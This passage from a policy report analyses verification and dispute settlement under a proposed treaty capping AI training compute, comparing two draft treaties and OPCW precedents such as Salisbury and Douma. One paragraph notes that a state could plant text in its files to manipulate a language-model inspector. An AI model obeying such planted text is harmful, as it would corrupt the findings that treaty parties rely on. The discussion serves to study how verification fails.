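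The states must also decide how long the right to challenge lasts. TAO's challenge period is short because a supplier is waiting for payment. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to reopen old records for as long as they are stored, so that a cheater would have to anticipate future detection software. State A would then have to guard up to 120 terabytes of checkpoints, along with the data, for years after the run, and would never be finally cleared.

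### Error or cheating

When a replay does not match the committed result, the mismatch alone does not show the cause. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. State A may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case.

The answer matters because of how verification deters cheating. Cankaya uses the covert-adversary model of the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a party is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection. Such a party has no reason to cheat if

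p × C > G,

where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. The checks do not have to be perfect: with p = 0.1, a cost of more than ten times the gain is enough. But a believable excuse weakens the deterrent. If only a fraction q of detected violations leads to a finding of cheating, the condition becomes p × q × C > G, and with q = 0.2 the cost must exceed 50 times the gain. The opposite policy, treating every mismatch as cheating, would soon destroy the agreement through false alarms. Cankaya recalls the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

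Baker and colleagues expect hardware errors to be rare enough to manage. They cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to about one per billion device-hours and another that found up to about 30. They suggest repeating any computation that produces a large discrepancy. State A's run took about 560,000 chip-hours, so the higher rate would predict about 0.02 memory errors if each chip counted as one device. The true number of hardware errors could be higher, because this estimate leaves out faults in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

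Repeating the check helps only if the error occurred during the check. If a bit flipped in the original run, State A continued from the wrong value and committed to the results that followed, so every correct replay will disagree with those results in the same way. The dispute game narrows the disagreement to a single operator, and the referee can look at the pattern of errors there. One wrong bit in one number suggests an accident, while errors throughout a matrix suggest a different program or a defective chip. Because this requires the referee to weigh evidence, State A could reasonably ask to be heard.

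A party might also cause faults on purpose. In Cankaya's design, a facility releases a result only if the two sides' computers agree, so a device can block a result by giving a wrong answer, and each blocked result can leak one bit of secret information. The states would therefore need to agree in advance on how many faults would count as suspicious.

For findings that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. The verifier would first ask for clarification, and they cite studies of arms control that found standing consultative commissions helpful for this. It could then investigate a particular facility or group of employees, and then ask for more intrusive access, such as tests that reveal more than a yes or no. In an extreme case, it could demand that State A switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. The last option is a penalty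 that is partial or imposed with some probability, which would discourage a state from building a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. State A would have to cooperate with most of these steps, and someone would need the authority to order them. Cankaya leaves the meaning of "investigation" open because the question is partly political.

Even a clear case of cheating may leave doubt about who was responsible, since a company could have deceived its own government. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report. A government can usually discover a violation on its territory sooner than a foreign verifier can. If it stays silent instead of reporting the company, suspicion falls on the government as well as the company.

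### Whether the treaty forbids the run

A state can describe a training run truthfully and still break the treaty. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who openly declares data that contains prohibited biological sequences. The records are genuine and every replay matches, so the remaining question is one of law or policy.

The cap on operations raises such questions too, although it looks like the easiest rule to apply. Suppose State A's computers crashed several times and it had to repeat 30,000 of its 100,000 steps from earlier checkpoints. Its chips performed 1.04 × 10^24 operations, which is over the cap, but the finished model reflects only 8 × 10^23. The two states might agree on these figures and still disagree about whether a "training run" includes repeated work. They could also disagree about whether to count the computation used to produce training data with another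 model. Baker and colleagues think such synthetic data may account for a growing share of training, and the treaty would have to specify how to treat it. Careful drafting could prevent some of these disputes, but developers will keep changing their methods after the treaty is signed.

Rules about content need more judgment. A computer can check unambiguously whether a model is on an approved list, as Cankaya notes, but someone has to decide whether to approve a new model or whether certain outputs amount to a forbidden use. Cankaya describes AI inspectors that could help, including a language model that reads confidential files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. State A could plant text in its files to manipulate the inspector, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem. People would also still have to deal with the cases marked unsure.

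A rule may also fail to serve its purpose. A model trained with fewer operations than the cap allows could still be dangerous, and a referee who applies the treaty as written would have to clear it.

### Runs that nobody declared

The one-step check can't detect training that a state never declared. If State A trains exactly as declared for 100,000 steps and then continues in secret for another 30,000, every interval it committed to will still pass any replay. A dispute game compares two accounts of the same computation, and nobody has given an account of the secret steps. State A could also have trained an entirely different model at a site unknown to State B.

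Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting for known data centres. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. State A's declared run would occupy about 257 chips for 90 days, and the 30,000 extra steps would take the same chips another 27 days. The verifier should be able to see a gap of that size, unless State A filled it with invented work. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could claim to have run a program more often than it did, or declare code full of useless calculations that its chips never performed.

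Scher and Thiergart propose finding hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to ensure that none left. Because developers can spread one training run over many sites, even fairly small data centres might need monitoring. The cap in this example would be especially hard to police because State A could exceed 10^24 operations with a few hundred chips, and Baker and colleagues' methods cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months.

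Other evidence could come from whistleblowers, interviews or State B's intelligence services. A referee would have to judge how reliable it was, perhaps without learning how State B obtained it. This is very different from checking a matrix multiplication, but it may matter more. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. If State A can easily hide a whole run, a better referee for its declared runs will make little difference.

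### Four kinds of duty

The referee's work divides into computation, custody of evidence, procedure and judgment, and the states could assign these to different bodies.

| Kind of duty | What the referee has to do | What State A and State B would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Recompute a disputed operator; replay sampled intervals; measure whether a result lies within the agreed tolerance | Does this checkpoint follow from the one before? |
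| Custody of evidence | Receive and date commitments; keep records safe and available; collect independent evidence of what the chips did; keep count of chips and chip-hours | Do these records come from the real run, and what were the chips doing during the other 27 days? |
| Procedure | Admit challenges; draw samples; appoint committee members; set deadlines; declare a default | Who chose these intervals, and did State A answer in time? |
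| Judgment | Set tolerances and the permitted number of faults; accept or reject excuses; distinguish errors from cheating; interpret the treaty; weigh evidence of undeclared runs; decide who was responsible | Was the wrong bit an accident, and do repeated steps count towards the cap? |

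## Powers to settle disputes in proposals for an international AI agency

An international agency could do all of this work, from recomputing a disputed operator to deciding whether repeated steps count towards the cap. Most of the detailed thinking so far is about inspection rather than settling disputes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven would send inspectors into data centres, and six provide for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because someone suspects a violation there. Only three include rerunning a declared workload. The paper treats the institutions that settle disputes and punish violations as a separate matter and does not cover them.

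Two related draft treaties set out governing bodies, voting rules and a dispute procedure, article by article. Both are linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. That goes well beyond a cap on training, but a narrower treaty could use much the same dispute procedure.

### An agency with three organs

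*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat.

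Every member state has one vote in the Conference, which sets overall policy, adopts the budget and considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it. The Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have a seat, and the Conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, with geographic balance. Each Council member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, needs two-thirds.

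The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the same cap as in the example of State A and State B. States must report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, so State A would have had to report its run of 8 × 10^23. It would have submitted all its training code and an estimate of the total computation, and given agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency had neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, State A could have gone ahead. The agency could also have asked for checkpoints, including the finished model.

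A referee with these powers would have most of the evidence before anyone complained. State A would give up a lot, because it must hand its model to an international body on request, whereas a commitment lets it keep the model in its own possession. The agency promises confidentiality, but State A would have to believe that none of the agency's employees works for State B.

Under Article VII, the Secretariat chooses how to check what chips are doing. Its methods can include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and "rerunning of declared workloads" at an agency facility. These reruns are the sampled re-execution that State B cannot do for itself, and no article requires a Council vote before each one. If the agency judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods verify that they stay off. The agency can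 require this without finding that anyone cheated. For State A, losing the use of a data centre because the agency is unsure could be worse than an adverse finding that only brings extra monitoring.

The draft's definitions would settle only some legal disputes. The draft measures training by the number of operations done, which suggests that State A's 30,000 repeated steps would count, but it does not mention restarts. It defines a "training run" as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so the computation a separate model uses to produce training data would apparently not count. The Secretariat can propose changes to technical definitions, and the Council votes on them if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. In an urgent case, the Director-General can change the cap immediately, for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

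### State B's complaint

Suppose State B believes State A used batches 30% larger than it declared. Under Article XI, State B notifies State A, the Director-General and the Council. State A must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

If State B is not satisfied with the answer, it may ask the Council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying the concern". The Council can have the Secretariat compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. State B can also request a challenge inspection, which requires majority approval from the Council. State A then has 24 hours to grant access. Both states must approve the inspectors. To prevent State A from delaying the inspection by rejecting one name after another, the agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors that states have approved beforehand.

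Meanwhile, the Secretariat reruns a sample of State A's intervals. With 100 chips, rerunning five intervals of 1,000 steps would take about 12 days, so State A's deadline for clarification would pass before the Secretariat had the results. Suppose the replay matches State A's records through step 63,417 and differs at step 63,418. The Secretariat checks its equipment, repeats the calculation and gets the same result.

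The Council then takes a political vote on the technical result. Sanctions under Article XI depend on whether the Council "determines there was a Treaty violation", and the draft sets no standard of proof. The Council does not have to accept the Secretariat's result, give reasons for rejecting it or decide by a set date. A majority could clear State A despite the failed replay, or find it in violation even if every interval matched.

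Governments would also have influenced the technical work before this vote. They decide whether the challenge inspection goes ahead, and a Council majority approves lasting changes to the verification methods. Those changes could presumably include adjusting the tolerance for numerical differences that arise without cheating, so the Council could make State A's result acceptable or unacceptable without discussing State A.

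Article IV of the draft treaty bars the agency from sharing information about a declared run unless "it determines that the declared training violates the Treaty". It must then give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. The draft does not specify which organ makes this determination. If the Secretariat can make it, every government would see the evidence before the Council voted, and the Council would find it awkward to ignore a failed replay. If only the Council can make it, a majority could keep the evidence from everyone else. When the agency clears State A, State B has no clear right to the records it would need to check the verdict, because the Council need only provide "appropriate information".

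### How much State A's own vote matters

No article requires an accused state to abstain, and if State A is a permanent member of the Security Council, it will always sit on the Council that judges it. Judging by the arithmetic, this does not seem to be a serious flaw.

Suppose all 15 members attend, including State A and State B. A finding needs eight votes, State B's own and seven more. If State A had to abstain, 14 members would vote, and a majority would still be eight. If both had to abstain, 13 would vote and a majority would be seven, so a finding would again need the votes of seven other governments. With a different attendance, State A's abstention could lower the threshold by at most one vote. The draft leaves open whether a majority means a majority of all members or of those voting. If it means all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The quorum is ten,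 so with minimum attendance, six votes might be enough for a finding.

Allies matter much more. Suppose State A has four firm allies on the Council, and each of the nine undecided governments has an independent 80% chance of voting to find a violation. State B needs seven of the nine votes and has a 74% chance of getting them. If State A has six allies, State B needs the votes of all seven undecided governments, and its chance falls to 21%.

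These odds determine q, the fraction of detected violations that lead to a finding, in the condition for deterrence, p × q × C > G. Here p is the chance that the checks detect cheating, C is the harm a finding does to State A, and G is what State A gains by cheating. If p is 10%, C must be more than about 14 times G when State A has four allies, and more than about 48 times G when it has six. These figures are only an illustration, because real governments do not vote independently and several may follow the same great power. They do suggest that State A might reduce its risk more easily by cultivating allies than by forging better records.

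State A could not appeal an adverse finding, and State B could not appeal an acquittal, because the draft allows appeals only over slow approval of training runs. The Conference may consider a compliance matter that the Council reports, but the draft gives it no power to overturn the Council's decision. States could later add an appeal or a duty to abstain only if every party accepted the change, because changes to the voting procedures count as amendments. If the Council recommends the change, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single rejection still blocks it.

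### From extra monitoring to military force

If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, restrict State A's AI activities, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. The draft's Protective Actions include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on hardware. The draft does not match penalties to violations, so the same majority that decides whether State A miscounted its batches could recommend an attack on its data centres.

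State B could act without waiting for this recommendation. Under Article XII, any member state may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits has this aim. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But State B decides for itself whether the evidence is credible and the case urgent. The Council reviews the action afterwards and, if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, can impose the same penalties on State B.

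The Council might therefore rule on the attack before it ruled on the training run. It would also lack some of the power it needs to enforce either ruling. If it asked the UN Security Council for binding sanctions, a permanent member could veto them, although that member has no veto in the agency. State A could also withdraw from the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters under the agency's supervision, and it would remain exposed to Protective Actions.

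### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same text but distributes power differently. Its Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the expert staff, the Coalition Technical Body. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them.

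| | If Anyone Builds It draft | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, five of them permanent | United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding of a violation | Majority | Apparently consensus |
| Veto over the technical staff | None | Each Council member |
| Reruns of declared workloads | At an agency facility | Coordinated by the technical body, no place given |
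| Access to the staff's information | Confidential unless the agency determines a violation | United States and China receive everything |
| Duty of an accused state to abstain | None | None |
| Appeal against a finding | None | None |

The dispute procedure has the same deadlines of 36 hours and five days. According to the commentary, it derives from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a clarification. Scher and colleagues shortened that period because AI moves quickly, and they hope states will wait for a ruling before resorting to force. Yet their Council has no deadline for its decision either. They also note that the chemical weapons treaty encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, a route that neither AI draft includes.

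If States A and B are the United States and China, in either order, the accused, State A, can veto the inspection and any result from the technical body that requires a decision. The consensus rule covers "all proactive" decisions of the Council. If a finding of violation counts as one, State A must agree to the finding against it. If it does not, the draft contains no rule for making such a finding. Requiring the accused to abstain would decide the outcome in this Council, unlike in one with 15 members, but it would leave State B as the only judge of its own complaint.

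In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services, rather than rely on the Council to resolve a conflict between them. The technical body gives them everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the nuclear missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side judged the other's compliance for itself. The two-member Council can referee disputes about third countries, as long as Washington and Beijing agree.

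The duty to share everything is hard to reconcile with the secrecy that State A wants. The same draft requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what is relevant to compliance. But on a literal reading, any training record that State A submits would be passed to State B. To prevent this, the negotiators would have to keep the most sensitive files away from the technical body or exempt them from the duty to share.

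The version with 15 members could rule against a great power, so it would be a better referee, but a great power would be less likely to sign the treaty. The two-member version might be easier to sign because it couldn't rule against a great power, though governments outside the pair might object to it for other reasons. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

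### Direct and indirect verification

Both drafts would have foreign or international staff check the chips themselves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this direct verification and contrast it with indirect verification, in which the checker relies on another institution to establish the facts. An international agency can verify directly, by having its own staff examine a training run, or indirectly, by examining how well State A's regulator supervises that state's AI companies.

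*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, describes a form of indirect verification called "jurisdictional certification". An international organisation would judge whether a country had written agreed standards into its own law, much as existing bodies do for aviation, shipping and finance. In another form of indirect verification, countries send experts to assess each other. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, uses such mutual evaluations.

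Harack and colleagues expect direct verification to appeal to a challenger because it gives more reliable information. They think a claimant is likely to prefer indirect verification because its own officials can protect its most valuable secrets.

In a dispute about a particular run, the choice of referee depends on whom State B suspects. If it believes that a company deceived State A's government, a domestic regulator is a plausible first judge because it has access to the company's files and can compel testimony. If State B suspects the government itself, a certificate from one of that government's agencies proves very little. Experts from a third country might help, but they would need direct access to the training records, which raises the problem of secrecy again.

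States could combine the two, with domestic regulators handling routine checks and an international body repeating them only in a dispute. The If Anyone Builds It draft combines them differently. It gives the agency direct access to data centres, but it also requires each state to set up a domestic authority that stays in touch with researchers and punishes violations of the draft's restrictions on AI research. Even a mixed system would have to give outsiders direct access in the hardest cases, and a state could still refuse it then.

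Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They think that institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure together, and that two states may not need one. An institution also has to be open enough for its members to trust it, but not so open that secrets leak. They regard this problem as an established field of study and do not pursue it. Their technical scheme gives both parties the result of a computer check, but the states still have to decide what happens if a check fails.

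### Chinese and UN plans

The organisations that governments have actually created have much weaker powers. China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

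Neither account mentions inspections, findings or disputes between members. The organisation could still help a referee by agreeing on technical standards that a dispute game needs before training starts, such as a common format for training records or a standard order of arithmetic. But Washington would be unlikely to accept its ruling in a dispute with Beijing, because the organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and grew out of a Chinese initiative.

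The United Nations has chosen to hold a dialogue on AI rather than adjudicate disputes. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel in August 2025. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal forum that reviews evidence and exchanges good practice but does not negotiate treaties. It meets for two days a year, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the UN's July 2025 draft, limits both bodies to non-military AI. That limit would exclude many of the training runs that rivals are most likely to dispute.

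Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. One would establish a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, which could help governments agree on what to measure. Another would compare a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory as ways to coordinate existing institutions. None of the six annexes covers how to decide whether a state has told the truth about a training run.

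### Who should have the last word on a technical result

A treaty could make the secretariat's technical rulings binding without a vote by governments. This seems clearly right for a one-step check. Whether an operator's output follows from its inputs under agreed arithmetic is a matter of fact, and anyone with the two records can repeat the calculation. A vote among 15 governments would also force those with no stake in the dispute to choose between two powerful states over the result of a matrix multiplication. They could accept a binding ruling without appearing to take sides.

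The argument weakens as the ruling requires more judgment. If the states have not agreed on the exact arithmetic, the secretariat has to apply a tolerance, and an honest state can fail the check. Even when a mismatch is certain, it does not show whether State A cheated or a chip made an error. No government is likely to let international officials decide alone on a question that may lead to the seizure of its chips or a military strike, and that reluctance seems reasonable.

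The secretariat's independence also has practical limits. In the 15-member draft, ten Council members can recall the Director-General, and might do so over an unwelcome ruling. Governments would have to carry out the sanctions, so a ruling they did not support would have little effect. Accused states have already rejected findings by existing inspectorates.

Leaving everything to the states avoids these problems but loses most of the benefit of a dispute game, because a Council that can ignore the referee's answer reopens the whole disagreement. A credible result matters even when the rivals are great powers that will each act on their own intelligence anyway, because other governments must decide whether to join sanctions, keep selling chips to State A or treat an attack by State B as self-defence.

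The two tasks can be separated. The secretariat would publish findings of fact on a short list of questions that the treaty defines in advance, such as whether a file matches its commitment or an output follows from its inputs. A finding would stand unless, say, ten of the 15 Council members voted to set it aside. The Council would still decide whether any mismatch was an accident, what the treaty means and what should follow. Under the draft's majority rule, with all members present, State A can block a finding if seven others also vote no. If the rule means a majority of all members, those seven need only abstain. If setting a finding aside took ten votes, State A would need nine other members to vote openly against a calculation that their own experts could repeat.

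Neither draft contains such a rule. To have a similar effect, the two-member version would have to exempt the technical body's findings of fact from the veto, while leaving the response to the Council. A great power could still reject the result, but it would have to identify the input or operation it considered wrong, and other governments could check that claim.

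## How states have contested findings of the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1997. It has the same three organs as the AI agency with a 15-member Council: a Conference of all member states, an Executive Council (41 members) and a Technical Secretariat. The questions it answers through laboratory work are almost as narrow as a one-step check, such as whether a soil sample contains the nerve agent sarin. Russia and Syria have nevertheless rejected its findings publicly and in detail, and State A might raise similar objections after losing a dispute.

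### From a sample to a finding

OPCW inspectors seal each sample they collect and record everyone who handles it afterwards. They split it into eight portions, some of which the inspected state may keep for its own tests. The inspectors analyse some of the material with an instrument that separates the chemicals in a mixture and identifies each one by the masses of its fragments, then compare the results with the OPCW's database.

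If a sample needs further analysis elsewhere, at least two designated laboratories in different countries examine it. According to slides by Atas, staff in the Netherlands give the sample a new code before sending it out. Each laboratory also receives a control sample, to which the OPCW has added a known chemical, and a blank, which should contain no chemicals of interest.

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must meet an international quality standard and keep passing proficiency tests, and it can lose its designation if it fails a test. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories worked on a case.

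| Step | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and a record of every handover | Someone swaps or contaminates the sample on the way | Someone planted the substance before the inspectors came |
| Splitting the sample | Nobody can repeat the test | The portions run out or decay |
| New codes | A laboratory favours one government | Its staff guess the origin from the news |
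| Control samples | A laboratory misses a chemical that is present | Outsiders mistake the added chemical for evidence |
| Blanks | Dirty equipment produces a false alarm | The contamination happened before collection |
| Several laboratories | One makes a mistake or takes a bribe | All of them use the same flawed method |

These steps establish which chemical a sample contains, but not who put it there. The Secretariat also cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, as the Director-General reminded member states in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

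### Salisbury and the control sample

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. On 16 March Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them.

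Russia proposed a joint Russian-British investigation before the results were out. The Executive Council rejected the proposal on 4 April, with 6 votes in favour, 15 against and 17 abstentions (Security Council Report, 2018). It needed the support of two-thirds of the 41 members, or 28 votes, so it would have failed even if everyone who abstained had voted for it. China, Iran, Pakistan and Azerbaijan were among those in favour, according to The Wire, which also reported that Britain had refused to give Russia samples to test.

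The Secretariat reported on 12 April that the laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but it did not say who had used it. Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from the Swiss laboratory in Spiez. According to RFE/RL, he cited a report dated 27 March and said it showed that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and one of its precursors. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that he also claimed NATO countries had stocked BZ, while Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it.

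The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the precursor, known as 3Q, came from a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two of the designated laboratories had found it there, as they were supposed to, and it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Russia's foreign ministry said this explanation did not fit its own analysis of the OPCW's report (The Moscow Times, 2018).

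The OPCW's confidentiality rules made this objection hard to answer. Üzümcü explained that the Secretariat withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identities. According to The Trench, the Spiez laboratory told Russian media that its contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything, and that the OPCW had refused Russia's request to name the laboratories involved. Governments therefore had to rely largely on the OPCW's own account to judge whether Lavrov's accusation against it was right.

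The OPCW could have committed to the recipes for its control samples before sending them out, by publishing a hash of each recipe combined with a long random string. After Lavrov's statement, it could have disclosed the recipe and string for the relevant sample, and anyone could have checked that it had already planned to add 3Q when the laboratories began work. This would not have proved what was in the vial, but it would have shown that the OPCW did not invent its explanation afterwards.

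Russia also objected over access and mandate, and wanted samples and a place in the investigation. The OPCW replied that its team had worked independently of Britain and other member states, and that its task was limited to technical assistance. This reply defended the chemical result against the charge that Britain had produced it, but gave Russia no way to repeat the test.

### The joint investigation in Syria

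The OPCW's fact-finding missions in Syria could establish only whether a chemical weapon had probably been used, not who was responsible. In August 2015 the UN Security Council therefore unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the perpetrators. The mechanism eventually blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and one sarin attack, and the armed group Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks.

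The sarin attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Two weeks later Russia and Iran asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a new, full investigation, and lost the vote. Russia's ambassador thanked Algeria, China, South Africa and Sudan for their support (Shulgin, 2017, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). The disagreement was over how the sarin had got there. Its presence was hardly in doubt, because designated laboratories also found it in samples that the Syrian government had supplied.

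In its report of 26 October 2017, the mechanism held the Syrian government responsible. Its evidence included impurities in the sarin that matched the precursor from Syria's old stockpile. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had taken no samples at the air base the aircraft had supposedly flown from. It also distrusted evidence that had passed through rebel territory. The mechanism replied that it had compared several kinds of evidence, and that what it could still have learned from a visit did not justify the danger of entering a conflict zone. The dispute was mainly about custody of the evidence, so better chemical analysis could not have settled it.

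Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October, arguing that the Council should read the report first. After the report came out, Russia vetoed two more drafts, on 16 and 17 November, which 11 and then 12 of the 15 members had supported. The mandate expired that month. An AI referee would be just as vulnerable if its mandate needed periodic renewal and an accused state or its ally could block the renewal.

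### A team that could name perpetrators

Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria (decision C-SS-4/DEC.3). The Secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019 and has published five reports.

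| Report | Attack | Weapon | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

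Russia maintained that the Conference had exceeded its powers. The OPCW (2023) reports that it asked Russia in January 2022 for any concrete information about the Douma attack. Russia answered that the decision creating the investigation team was invalid, so the treaty's duty to cooperate did not apply. The Conference had based that decision on its general responsibility to review compliance, and the Convention also requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin. Russia's objection has some basis, since no article expressly creates such a team, but the OPCW's reading seems better.

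The team applies the standard of "reasonable grounds", which is common among international fact-finding bodies. Only governments can make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. In July 2020, three months after the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its earlier declaration. Syria did neither. In April 2021, it called the Saraqib finding "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The following week, on 21 April, the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, but this did not lead Syria to reveal the missing weapons. Newsday describes the suspension as the first such sanction against a member state.

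### Douma and the dissenting inspectors

The attack on Douma, a rebel-held city near Damascus, led to the longest dispute. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in an apartment building with a gas cylinder on its roof. Investigators found a second cylinder in a bedroom nearby. Russia at first welcomed an OPCW mission and promised to help it, according to a redacted interim report published by Bellingcat (2020). But the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April, a week before the inspectors reached the building.

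The fact-finding mission's final report, published on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The report did not name a perpetrator, but its account was consistent with cylinders having been dropped from the air.

Two staff members disagreed, and their objections became public through leaks. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had written an assessment in which he judged it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. A second inspector had complained in June 2018 that managers had made misleading edits to an interim report. He said that the laboratories had found only traces of chlorinated compounds, some as low as one or two parts per billion, and that the edits concealed this.

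In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, Director-General Fernando Arias replied that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding mission, which Henderson disputes, and had worked with incomplete information. The second inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. These points explain why the two might have missed later evidence, but they do not show whether their technical arguments were wrong. Because the inquiry dealt with breaches of confidentiality rather than the science, Russia could continue to present the dissent as suppressed evidence.

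The attribution team re-examined the technical questions. Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack, perhaps by bringing in bodies and cylinders and spreading household bleach. Bleach and chlorine gas can leave some of the same traces, so the team looked for a trace that bleach could not have left.

A designated laboratory found trichlorophenol and tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room beneath the rooftop cylinder. These compounds form when chlorine atoms attach to phenols, ring-shaped molecules that concrete can contain. The atoms attach one at a time, and each makes the next harder to attach. Bleach can add three, producing trichlorophenol, but according to the team's chemist, adding a fourth to make tetrachlorophenol takes chlorine gas at high concentration. A sample from the street, 20 metres from the entrance, contained no reportable chlorinated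 phenols, which was evidence against general contamination from sources such as pesticides.

This answers much of the objection about faint traces, because the argument depends on which compound formed as well as how much of it there was. However, a third party, not the inspectors, collected the sample containing tetrachlorophenol on 8 April 2018, and the team reconstructed its custody until a designated laboratory received it on 24 July. Someone who distrusts that account can still reject the strongest chemical evidence.

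The team also had specialists simulate almost 80,000 trajectories and commissioned two outside institutions to run trials in which they dropped cylinders. It concluded from these results, 66 witness statements and other evidence that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom it could name. Anyone with the software could repeat a simulation, but people can still disagree about the height, angle of impact and roof strength used in it.

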